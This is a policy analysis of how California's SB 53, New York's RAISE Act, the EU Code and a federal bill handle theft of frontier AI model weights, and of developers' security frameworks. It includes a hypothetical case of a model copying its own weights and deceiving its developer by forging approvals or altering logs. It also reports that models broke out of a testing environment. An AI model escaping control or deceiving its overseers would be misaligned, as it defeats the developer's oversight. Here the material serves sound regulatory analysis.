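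The Commerce Department would therefore learn of silent espionage, which the EU's Code requires companies to report only to EU authorities. State attorneys general could also request the reports.

The July text differed from California's law on weights in several other ways:

- The framework must cover "nonpublic" weights instead of "unreleased" ones, which removes the doubt about models sold online.
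- Developers that redact a published document must send Commerce the full version.
- Commerce must set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include a minimum level of weight security.
- An outside auditor must check every year that a large developer follows its framework.
- A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI, so a well-funded start-up with modest sales could qualify.

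The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their frameworks were adequate, a question the audits dropped from California's bill would not have covered.

The bill's reasons are closer to California's than to those behind section 6601. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's, so it doesn't include a rival country's progress. Removing the injury condition fits the misuse argument and the Chinese-theft argument equally well, so it doesn't show which the drafters had in mind.

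A narrower Senate bill, S. 4656, would cover companies that provide frontier models to a federal department under contract. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes theft of weights and unauthorised access to them, according to the text published by GovInfo. The definition also expressly includes some cases in which a model acts autonomously, so the drafters were evidently concerned about loss of control as well as theft.

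The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reported that a revised version set no binding federal safety standards, so the revision may have dropped the July provision on minimum requirements. Without that provision, Commerce might learn promptly that someone had stolen a model but have no power to require better protection for the next one.

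## What developers have committed to under these rules

California's law and the EU Code largely let developers choose which attackers to defend against, so the strength of both depends on what developers have promised. They have publicly promised fairly little. Anthropic's safety policy treats security against leading states as a goal for the whole industry rather than an obligation for Anthropic. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify any outside attacker, and Mistral, the leading European developer, has no public framework. When these companies explain why they care about dangerous models, they cite mass harm and hardly ever mention a rival country's gain.

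### The documents and the harms they define

Companies began publishing safety policies before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including five of the six below. Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep two documents, one written to comply with the law and one voluntary. The legal documents are Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026).

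The table shows developers' commitments as of July 2026. Much of it draws on the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine developers.

| Developer | Version before SB 53 took effect | Latest public version | What marks a model as dangerous | Harm to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | March 2026 (legal), July 2026 (voluntary) | Help with chemical or biological weapons, automated AI research, and sabotage by the model | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (legal document) |
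| OpenAI | April 2025, still in use | May 2026 (legal) | Three tiers of ability in each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (legal document) |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0 | April 2026 (version 3.1) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | "Severe harm", with no figure |
| Meta | July 2025 | April 2026 | A substantial contribution to a catastrophe through hacking, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control | Described outcomes, with no overall figure |
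| xAI | August 2025 | June 2026 | In the 2025 text, test results on biology and chemistry and on loss of control | In the 2025 text, over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Mistral | None | None | No thresholds published | None published |

The laws have clearly changed how some companies define a catastrophe. OpenAI's voluntary framework counts harm as severe only when it involves thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal documents both use California's much lower figures. A similar effect on security is harder to find.

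### Anthropic's retreat on insiders and states

In 2025 Anthropic promised a set of protections called ASL-3 for models that might help people make biological or similar weapons. For security, it set itself the standard of being "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the purpose was to prevent catastrophic misuse. Anthropic planned controls such as giving staff only temporary access to weights, with another employee's approval, and planting fake weights to catch intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

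In May 2025, shortly before it released the first model with these protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers its policy covered. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, but still covered less sophisticated insiders not compromised by a state. The change was therefore smaller than Campos suggested in describing it as removing insiders.

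The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic thought a weapons catastrophe would involve many people having an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For models that speed up AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself.

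This reasoning only works if the concern is misuse. Someone worried about Chinese theft would care a lot about a single employee working for Chinese intelligence, because China would need only one copy. Even as an argument about misuse, it seems to underrate leaks, since one employee could post the weights online and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic could reply that few employees could do this and fewer would want to.

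In its current policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. But it writes that it "cannot commit" to following such recommendations unilaterally. For the second kind of model, it promises to research defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it had started those projects by April 2026.

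Anthropic's commitment for today's models has stayed roughly the same since May 2025, but its commitment for more dangerous future models has weakened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors have strong protections.

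Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. This argument applies better to pausing than to guarding weights, because a company can improve its security without stopping work. It still partly applies to security, because a thief who wants a dangerous model can take the worst-guarded one of similar ability, so one company's spending on SL4 improves safety less if its rivals stay at SL2. That supports a mandate covering all of them, and Anthropic itself writes that outside governance of all the relevant developers would probably be the best solution.

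Under the policy, the attackers who matter are those outside a credible safety regime, whatever their nationality. Developers inside one needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. A Chinese laboratory that joined such a regime would apparently no longer count as a threat, which would make little sense to someone worried about losing America's lead. The passage closest to the argument about Chinese theft is about automated research and mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

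### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its California framework and the public summary of its EU framework. Its security section covers encryption of weights, approval by more than one person, limits on how fast data can leave, staff screening and sandboxes. Insiders are the only attackers it identifies. It cites general standards such as ISO 27001 but no RAND level, and it states no increase in security for models that reach a higher risk tier.

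OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* ties security requirements to a model's capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires security controls once a model reaches "High" capability. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI still uses this framework, so its commitments haven't weakened, but the document that California can enforce is less specific about when security must improve.

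Google DeepMind publishes a security level, which the Future of Life Institute records as "SL2+" for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or manipulation. SL2 is meant to stop only opportunistic hackers. Google has signed the EU Code, whose minimum is close to SL3, so its Security Goal must promise more than SL2. Updates to Google DeepMind's framework have added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use, but they don't show that protection against theft has increased.

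### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 with a longer one that describes the dangers of its models in more detail. It rates models as moderate, high or critical risk. A model is critical if, for example, merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. To assess hacking risk, Meta uses scores on a simple set of tests and then a harder one. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so outsiders can't tell what result would lead Meta to tighten its protections.

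xAI (2025) dated its first framework under SB 53 just two days before the law took effect, and xAI (2026) replaced it six months later. The company's August 2025 policy had set numerical limits for some risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, it didn't explain which safeguards a model would need if it exceeded them.

Mistral, a leading European developer, has signed the whole EU Code. It also signed an earlier set of voluntary commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which ask companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. But it has no public framework, so outsiders can't find out which attackers it expects to stop. This doesn't prove that Mistral broke the Code, because under the Code, companies send the full documents to the AI Office, and Mistral may have no model that the security chapter covers.

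### Wording and redactions

Some of the gaps come from definitions. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider partly as someone who can get access to "systems that process model weights". The policy did not make clear whether this included a cloud company's staff, who can physically reach the machines. If it did, Anthropic had excluded many more people than the word "insider" suggests.

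According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's legal document mainly covers released models, though it may also apply to some internal uses. OpenAI assesses the risks of released models, but those of internal models only "in some cases." Its security measures do cover unreleased weights, but a company that doesn't fully assess an internal model may not know how much protection that model needs. The index's reviewers urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal models before using them widely within the company.

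Anthropic may redact its regular risk reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to obey the law. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose every redaction in the public version. The policy requires an outside review, with access to the redacted material, when the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that meets the policy's definition of being able to automate AI research. It also requires one when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, asks for it, though that review may be private. Without a published review, the public mostly has to trust Anthropic's description of its own defences.

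### Grades and investigations

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the best-known independent assessment, shows mixed results. The table compares its safety-framework grades from 2025 with those from July 2026.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

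These grades cover whole frameworks, so security is only part of them. Seven experts each decided how much each piece of evidence should count, and a one-step change in a grade could easily reflect those decisions. They relied on public documents and companies' survey answers. Nobody tried to break in, so a good grade shows that a company has described its risk management well, not that its model weights are safe.

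The index also left out some of the documents that developers produced because of the laws. For OpenAI, it used the company's voluntary framework from April 2025, because the one it published to comply with the law came out only days before the index's evidence cutoff of 3 June. For xAI, it used the August 2025 policy, which the company had already replaced.

Reviewers were more critical of the overall trend. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported their finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model came near a danger threshold. These promises had mattered for security too, because they committed a company to pausing if its defences weren't ready.

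The EU's AI Office has gone further than grading, but its October investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns models that hacked other firms, not stolen weights. The OpenAI case still shows how little some security promises commit a company to. OpenAI's framework describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that a model normally has limited access to outside networks. OpenAI then disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment. The description could still be accurate, because a company can use a sandbox without promising that models can't escape it.

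### Whether the duty rewards weak promises

A law that punishes companies for breaking their commitments but not for making weak ones gives them a reason to commit to less. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law also has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

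The split between legal and voluntary documents fits this objection. Anthropic put its SL4 goal in its voluntary policy, and OpenAI put its link between capability and security in its voluntary framework. But both companies give other reasons for the split. OpenAI writes that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws, and Anthropic wants room to describe best practice beyond what the laws require. Anthropic had also narrowed its list of attackers before California passed SB 53, so companies evidently weaken their promises without any legal pressure. I think the incentive is real, but these documents are weak evidence that it has changed what companies wrote.

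Defenders of disclosure reply that outsiders can compare published promises and officials can enforce them. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would ensure companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly retreated from its own voluntary policy, publishing the new version with its reasons. SB 53 allowed this because it binds Anthropic to its compliance framework, not to its voluntary policy.

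Readers can't currently rank OpenAI's list of controls against Google's "SL2+" because the companies don't describe their security in similar terms. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the EU Code, shows how a promise might be clearer. The developer must reach SL3 before it develops a model that succeeds half the time on hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. An outsider could check the model's score and would know which attackers the company had promised to stop.

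A promise to use a particular control is easier to enforce than a promise to stop a named attacker, which is hard to prove broken until someone steals the weights. OpenAI's framework commits it to encrypting stored weights, for example, and an employee could show the Attorney General that a copy was unencrypted. California may therefore find OpenAI's framework easier to enforce than a more ambitious one, even though the public learns less from it about which attackers OpenAI could withstand. The objection is weaker in Europe, because a company that signs the Code can't set its Security Goal below the level of a well-organised criminal group.

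## Five theft cases tested against the rules

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt. Neither California's law nor New York's amended law would require the developer to tell the government. The EU Code would probably require a report within five days, and the RAISE Act as first passed would probably have required one within 72 hours.

The five cases are invented. In each, the developer is an American company with revenue above $500 million that trains frontier models, operates in New York, sells in Europe and has signed the EU Code. It has not offered the model for download, and no open model matches it. Each case also assumes that the developer discovers what happened, although a competent spy might go undetected.

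SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The original RAISE Act gave them 72 hours to tell New York's Attorney General and homeland security division. The amended Act keeps that deadline, but the reports go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Under the Code, developers report to the EU's AI Office.

| Case | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed | EU Code |
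|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service copies weights, no injuries | Prevent: follow own published practices. Report: no | Prevent: reasonable protections. Report: probably | Prevent: if the company expects such an attacker. Report: probably, in five days |
| Insider sells weights, criminals do $200 million of damage | Prevent: follow own published practices. Report: no | Prevent: reasonable protections. Report: very probably | Prevent: yes. Report: yes, in five days |
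| Model copies its own weights, no injuries | Prevent: follow own published practices. Report: only if the model deceived its developer | Prevent: appropriate safeguards. Report: probably | Prevent: yes. Report: probably, in five days |
| Thieves take code and research secrets | Prevent: no. Report: no | Prevent: no specific duty. Report: probably not | Prevent: general network security. Report: probably, in five days |
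| Rival trains on the model's answers | Prevent: no. Report: no | Prevent: only if it could lead to critical harm. Report: possibly | Prevent: no. Report: no |

### A foreign service copies the weights

SB 53 requires the developer to follow its published security practices, so the theft puts the developer in breach only if it had failed to follow them. The developer must also report "critical safety incidents". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, these include unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

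The injury condition more naturally limits access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object in the sentence. Someone who wanted the theft reported could argue that the condition limits only exfiltration. The theft would then be reportable as unauthorised access, since nobody can copy weights without access to them. But under that reading, when no one is injured, access would have to be reported while exfiltration, the more serious act, would not.

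The drafting history supports the same conclusion. In their September 2025 analysis, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that amendments made in response to opponents had narrowed some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Only the item on weights gained a harm condition between July and September.

A spy's copying of valuable weights would not by itself count as harm from a catastrophic risk, which developers must also report. Such harm can mean the loss of more than $1 billion of property, including intangible property, and a leading model's weights might be worth that much. But the loss must come from an incident in which the model does something on the Act's list, such as helping with a weapon or evading control. A model does none of these things when it is copied, and its owner still has the original.

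The developer may stay silent, but the Act forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that had just lost its weights would therefore take a legal risk if it announced that they were safe.

The condition depends on whether someone is injured, not on how dangerous the theft is. Read literally, it would cover a burglar breaking a guard's arm while stealing a disk of weights, but not a hostile army copying the same weights over the network.

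The amended RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline makes no difference here. New York could still learn of a silent theft indirectly if Congress adopted a reporting rule without the injury condition. The office may let developers comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and the New York State Senate's text requires developers that do so to send the office copies of their federal reports.

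The reporting duty in the RAISE Act as passed covered a theft that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A copy in hostile hands seems to raise that risk, but the definition of critical harm left room to argue otherwise. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if, among other conditions, better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. If a developer with excellent defences had lost its model to the kind of state operation that RAND thought nobody could stop, it could have argued that nothing the thieves did next would be critical harm, so the theft had not raised the risk of any. On that reading, companies with better security would have had less to report. The argument fits the Act's wording, but a court would probably have resisted it because the duty existed to warn officials.

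The EU Code's five-day deadline probably covers silent theft, even though a developer could argue that a theft without harm isn't a "serious incident". The developer could also argue that the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies the deadline only when the "involvement of their model" led to the breach, and here the model was just what the thieves took. But the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes copying by "an unauthorised actor", and this second argument would leave those words with almost no effect.

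The Commission's other documents help little. Its draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems but not the separate duty on general-purpose models. The reporting template it published for those models in November 2025 is a set of fields to fill in, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). A company that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's own duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay", quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. No text that applies to such a company defines exfiltration as a serious incident.

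Even if a signatory won the argument about harm, the theft could still be a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The five-day deadline doesn't apply to near misses. The company must update its Model Report if the near miss materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, but it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, so the AI Office might hear of the theft weeks or months late.

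### Why California waits for an injury

On its own, the injury condition suggests the drafters cared about physical harm to the public and not about a rival's gain. One of SB 53's findings describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", and the silent theft of an undeployed model has no such impacts. Another finding fits the condition badly because it calls for prompt reports of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* similarly explained that governments need these reports to intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes". A report made after the first injury can still serve that purpose if the harm builds slowly, but it comes too late if the catastrophe itself causes the first injury.

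The drafters made the change partly because they were wary of over-reporting, and with good reason. According to the committee staff's July analysis, the July text covered unauthorised access to the weights of any foundation model belonging to a large developer, including small models. A company might have had to report a contractor who opened an old research model after their permission had expired.

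But the drafters didn't need an injury condition to avoid trivial reports. The July text also covered any model that deceived its developer to get around controls, and by September they had narrowed that item to cases of "materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's legislature had passed a similar test for stolen weights in June. California's drafters could have used a risk test for theft too, but they chose the much stricter injury condition. Compromise with industry explains that choice better than a wish to avoid trivial reports, although the committee's staff didn't say which opponent had asked for it.

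The final definition is therefore weak evidence that the drafters never thought about spying. New York's definition is even weaker evidence, because Hochul had asked for California's text as a whole.

### An insider sells the weights to criminals

All of these texts cover theft by insiders. The two state laws now in force or due to start require developers to describe their defences against "internal parties". The Code's minimum Security Goal covers both insiders and criminal groups, so a developer that signed it had to plan for a theft almost exactly like this one.

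SB 53's item on stolen weights doesn't apply because neither the sale nor the attack injured anyone. The other item that might apply is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the attack cost $200 million, a fifth of the $1 billion threshold in that definition. The criminals also directed the model, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

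The developer would not have to report an attack that people had directed even if the losses had reached $2 billion, and losses of $200 million would be too small to require a report even if the criminals had left the model to work alone.

The oversight condition is hard to apply if, for example, criminals choose a victim, start the model and come back the next day. Choosing the victim is a human intervention, but it may not be a "meaningful" one if the model then finds the flaws, breaks in and takes the data by itself. As models do more of the work, more attacks could meet the condition. The developer often couldn't tell whether an attack did, since it can't see what happens on the criminals' machines.

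California's drafters also narrowed which losses can be added together. The July text covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final Act covers only damage from a "single incident". Ten attacks that each caused $200 million in damage would probably stay below the threshold, even if one gang carried them all out with the same stolen model.

A single injury would change the result. If the attack shut down a hospital and a patient died, the theft would arguably have resulted in a death, and the developer would then have to report it regardless of the attack's cost or who directed it.

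The $200 million attack does count as an incident under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, whose definition includes weight theft that damages property, with no minimum amount. But the chapter uses this definition only to decide which employees it protects, so the company could still say nothing about the theft. The difference between the two chapters' definitions looks like an edit that someone made in one and missed in the other, though the drafters may have intended it, since protecting staff burdens companies less than filing reports. New York's amended law has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

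The RAISE Act as passed would very probably have required a report. Its threshold for critical harm was also $1 billion, but the developer had to report a theft that merely raised the risk of such harm. The fact that a gang bought the model and has already attacked someone with it is strong evidence that the risk rose. The 72-hour reporting period would have started once the developer had reason to believe that the theft had raised the risk, possibly before the attack.

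The Code is clearest on this case. The theft must be reported within five days, and the damage leaves little doubt that it was a serious incident. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline would be two days. The Code applies regardless of who directed the model and has no billion-dollar threshold.

The states' results suggest that the drafters had mass harm and machines acting alone in mind. A high threshold is an ordinary way to keep a law on catastrophes from covering everyday crime, but the oversight condition probably needs another explanation. For crimes committed by a model, California's July text and an intermediate version published by the New York State Senate both required only "limited human intervention". Both states later changed this to no meaningful intervention, and California extended the condition to cyberattacks, which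 the trade groups had complained about. Drafters worried about criminals using stolen models would have had little reason to want that change.

### A model copies its own weights

SB 53's clause on weights covers transfer by "internal or external parties", and a lawyer might object that a model isn't a party. But the law separately requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The Code covers models more directly, counting them among insiders and listing sandboxes as a defence.

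If nobody gets hurt, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a report only when the model dangerously deceived its developer. The developer would probably have to report a model that forged an employee's approval or altered the logs, but might not have to report one that found an unguarded connection and copied itself openly, even though the outcome is the same.

Deception during testing is exempt only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer to escape a test of its hacking skills, the exemption might not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. This could matter because models have already broken out of a testing environment.

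The argument about the value of the weights is also less far-fetched here than in the spying case. Evading the developer's control is on the Act's list of things a model must do for a disaster to count, so an escaped copy worth more than $1 billion might meet the definition without hurting anyone. But the developer would still have its own copy, so a court would probably not call the escape a loss of property.

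California's Office of Emergency Services might still learn of the escape, because large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that reassessed its risks after an escape would have to summarise the result. New York's amended law has the same requirement, except that New York's office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

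The RAISE Act as passed listed the "escape" of weights alongside theft, so it would probably have required a report within 72 hours. The Code's five-day rule fits this case better than it fits spying, because the model's involvement plainly led to the breach. The developer could still argue that an escape without harm isn't a serious incident.

All these texts reflect some fear of losing control. But the two states' current definitions treat deception as more urgent than escape, and it is hard to see why, since escape is harder to reverse. More likely, the drafters narrowed the list item by item and didn't compare the results.

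### Thieves take code and research secrets

The security clauses and reporting duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act cover only model weights, which both laws define as numerical parameters, so the theft of training code alone triggers neither. Neither law requires a developer to promise in its framework to protect its code, but a developer that made such a promise would have to keep it.

There is a weak argument that the RAISE Act as passed would have required the developer to report the theft. The Act counted a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident, and a break-in that reached the company's research secrets could be such a failure. But the developer would have had to report it only if it raised the risk of critical harm, and the Act tied that harm to the developer's use, storage or release of a frontier *model*. If the thief used the code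 to train a different model, the harm would come from that model.

The same Act defined trade secrets to include any "method, technique, process, procedure, program, or code" with economic value that its owner keeps secret. New York's drafters used this definition only to let developers redact parts of published documents. SB 53 also mentions trade secrets only as a reason for companies and officials to withhold information. The drafters in both states worried that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but they wrote no duty to protect them from theft.

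That fits the catastrophic-misuse argument better than the Chinese-theft argument, though only weakly, given that federal law already punishes the theft of trade secrets.

The Code's definition of exfiltration still includes "associated assets", a term from earlier drafts, but its detailed protections no longer do. Training secrets probably count as such assets, so the developer would have five days to report their theft. But the only measures that would protect the developer's own code are general ones, such as multifactor login and regular software updates. If the drafters had wanted to stop industrial espionage, they probably would have required specific protection as well as a report.

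### A rival trains on the model's answers

The rival in this case opens thousands of accounts under false names and collects millions of the model's answers. It never accesses the weights, so SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require nothing of the developer. Under the Code, the developer's monitoring after release may include collecting information about "breaches of the model's use restrictions", so the developer might notice the copying. It would have no duty to report it unless a serious incident followed.

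The RAISE Act as passed might have covered this case. It required protections against "unauthorized access to, or misuse of, the frontier models", and not only their weights. The list of safety incidents in the New York State Senate's text also included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which plausibly describes a rival that uses false names to get around a ban. The developer would still have needed evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and there would be no such evidence if the rival only wanted a better office assistant. But if the rival published a copy that had no safeguards and could help design biological weapons, the developer would probably have had to report the copying within 72 hours.

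On this reading, the Act as passed treated distillation as a problem only when it spread dangerous abilities, whatever the rival's country. The legislators knew enough about distillation to define it, so they didn't leave out the rival's commercial gain through ignorance. Heavy use by an honest customer can also look much like copying, so a broader duty would have produced many useless reports.
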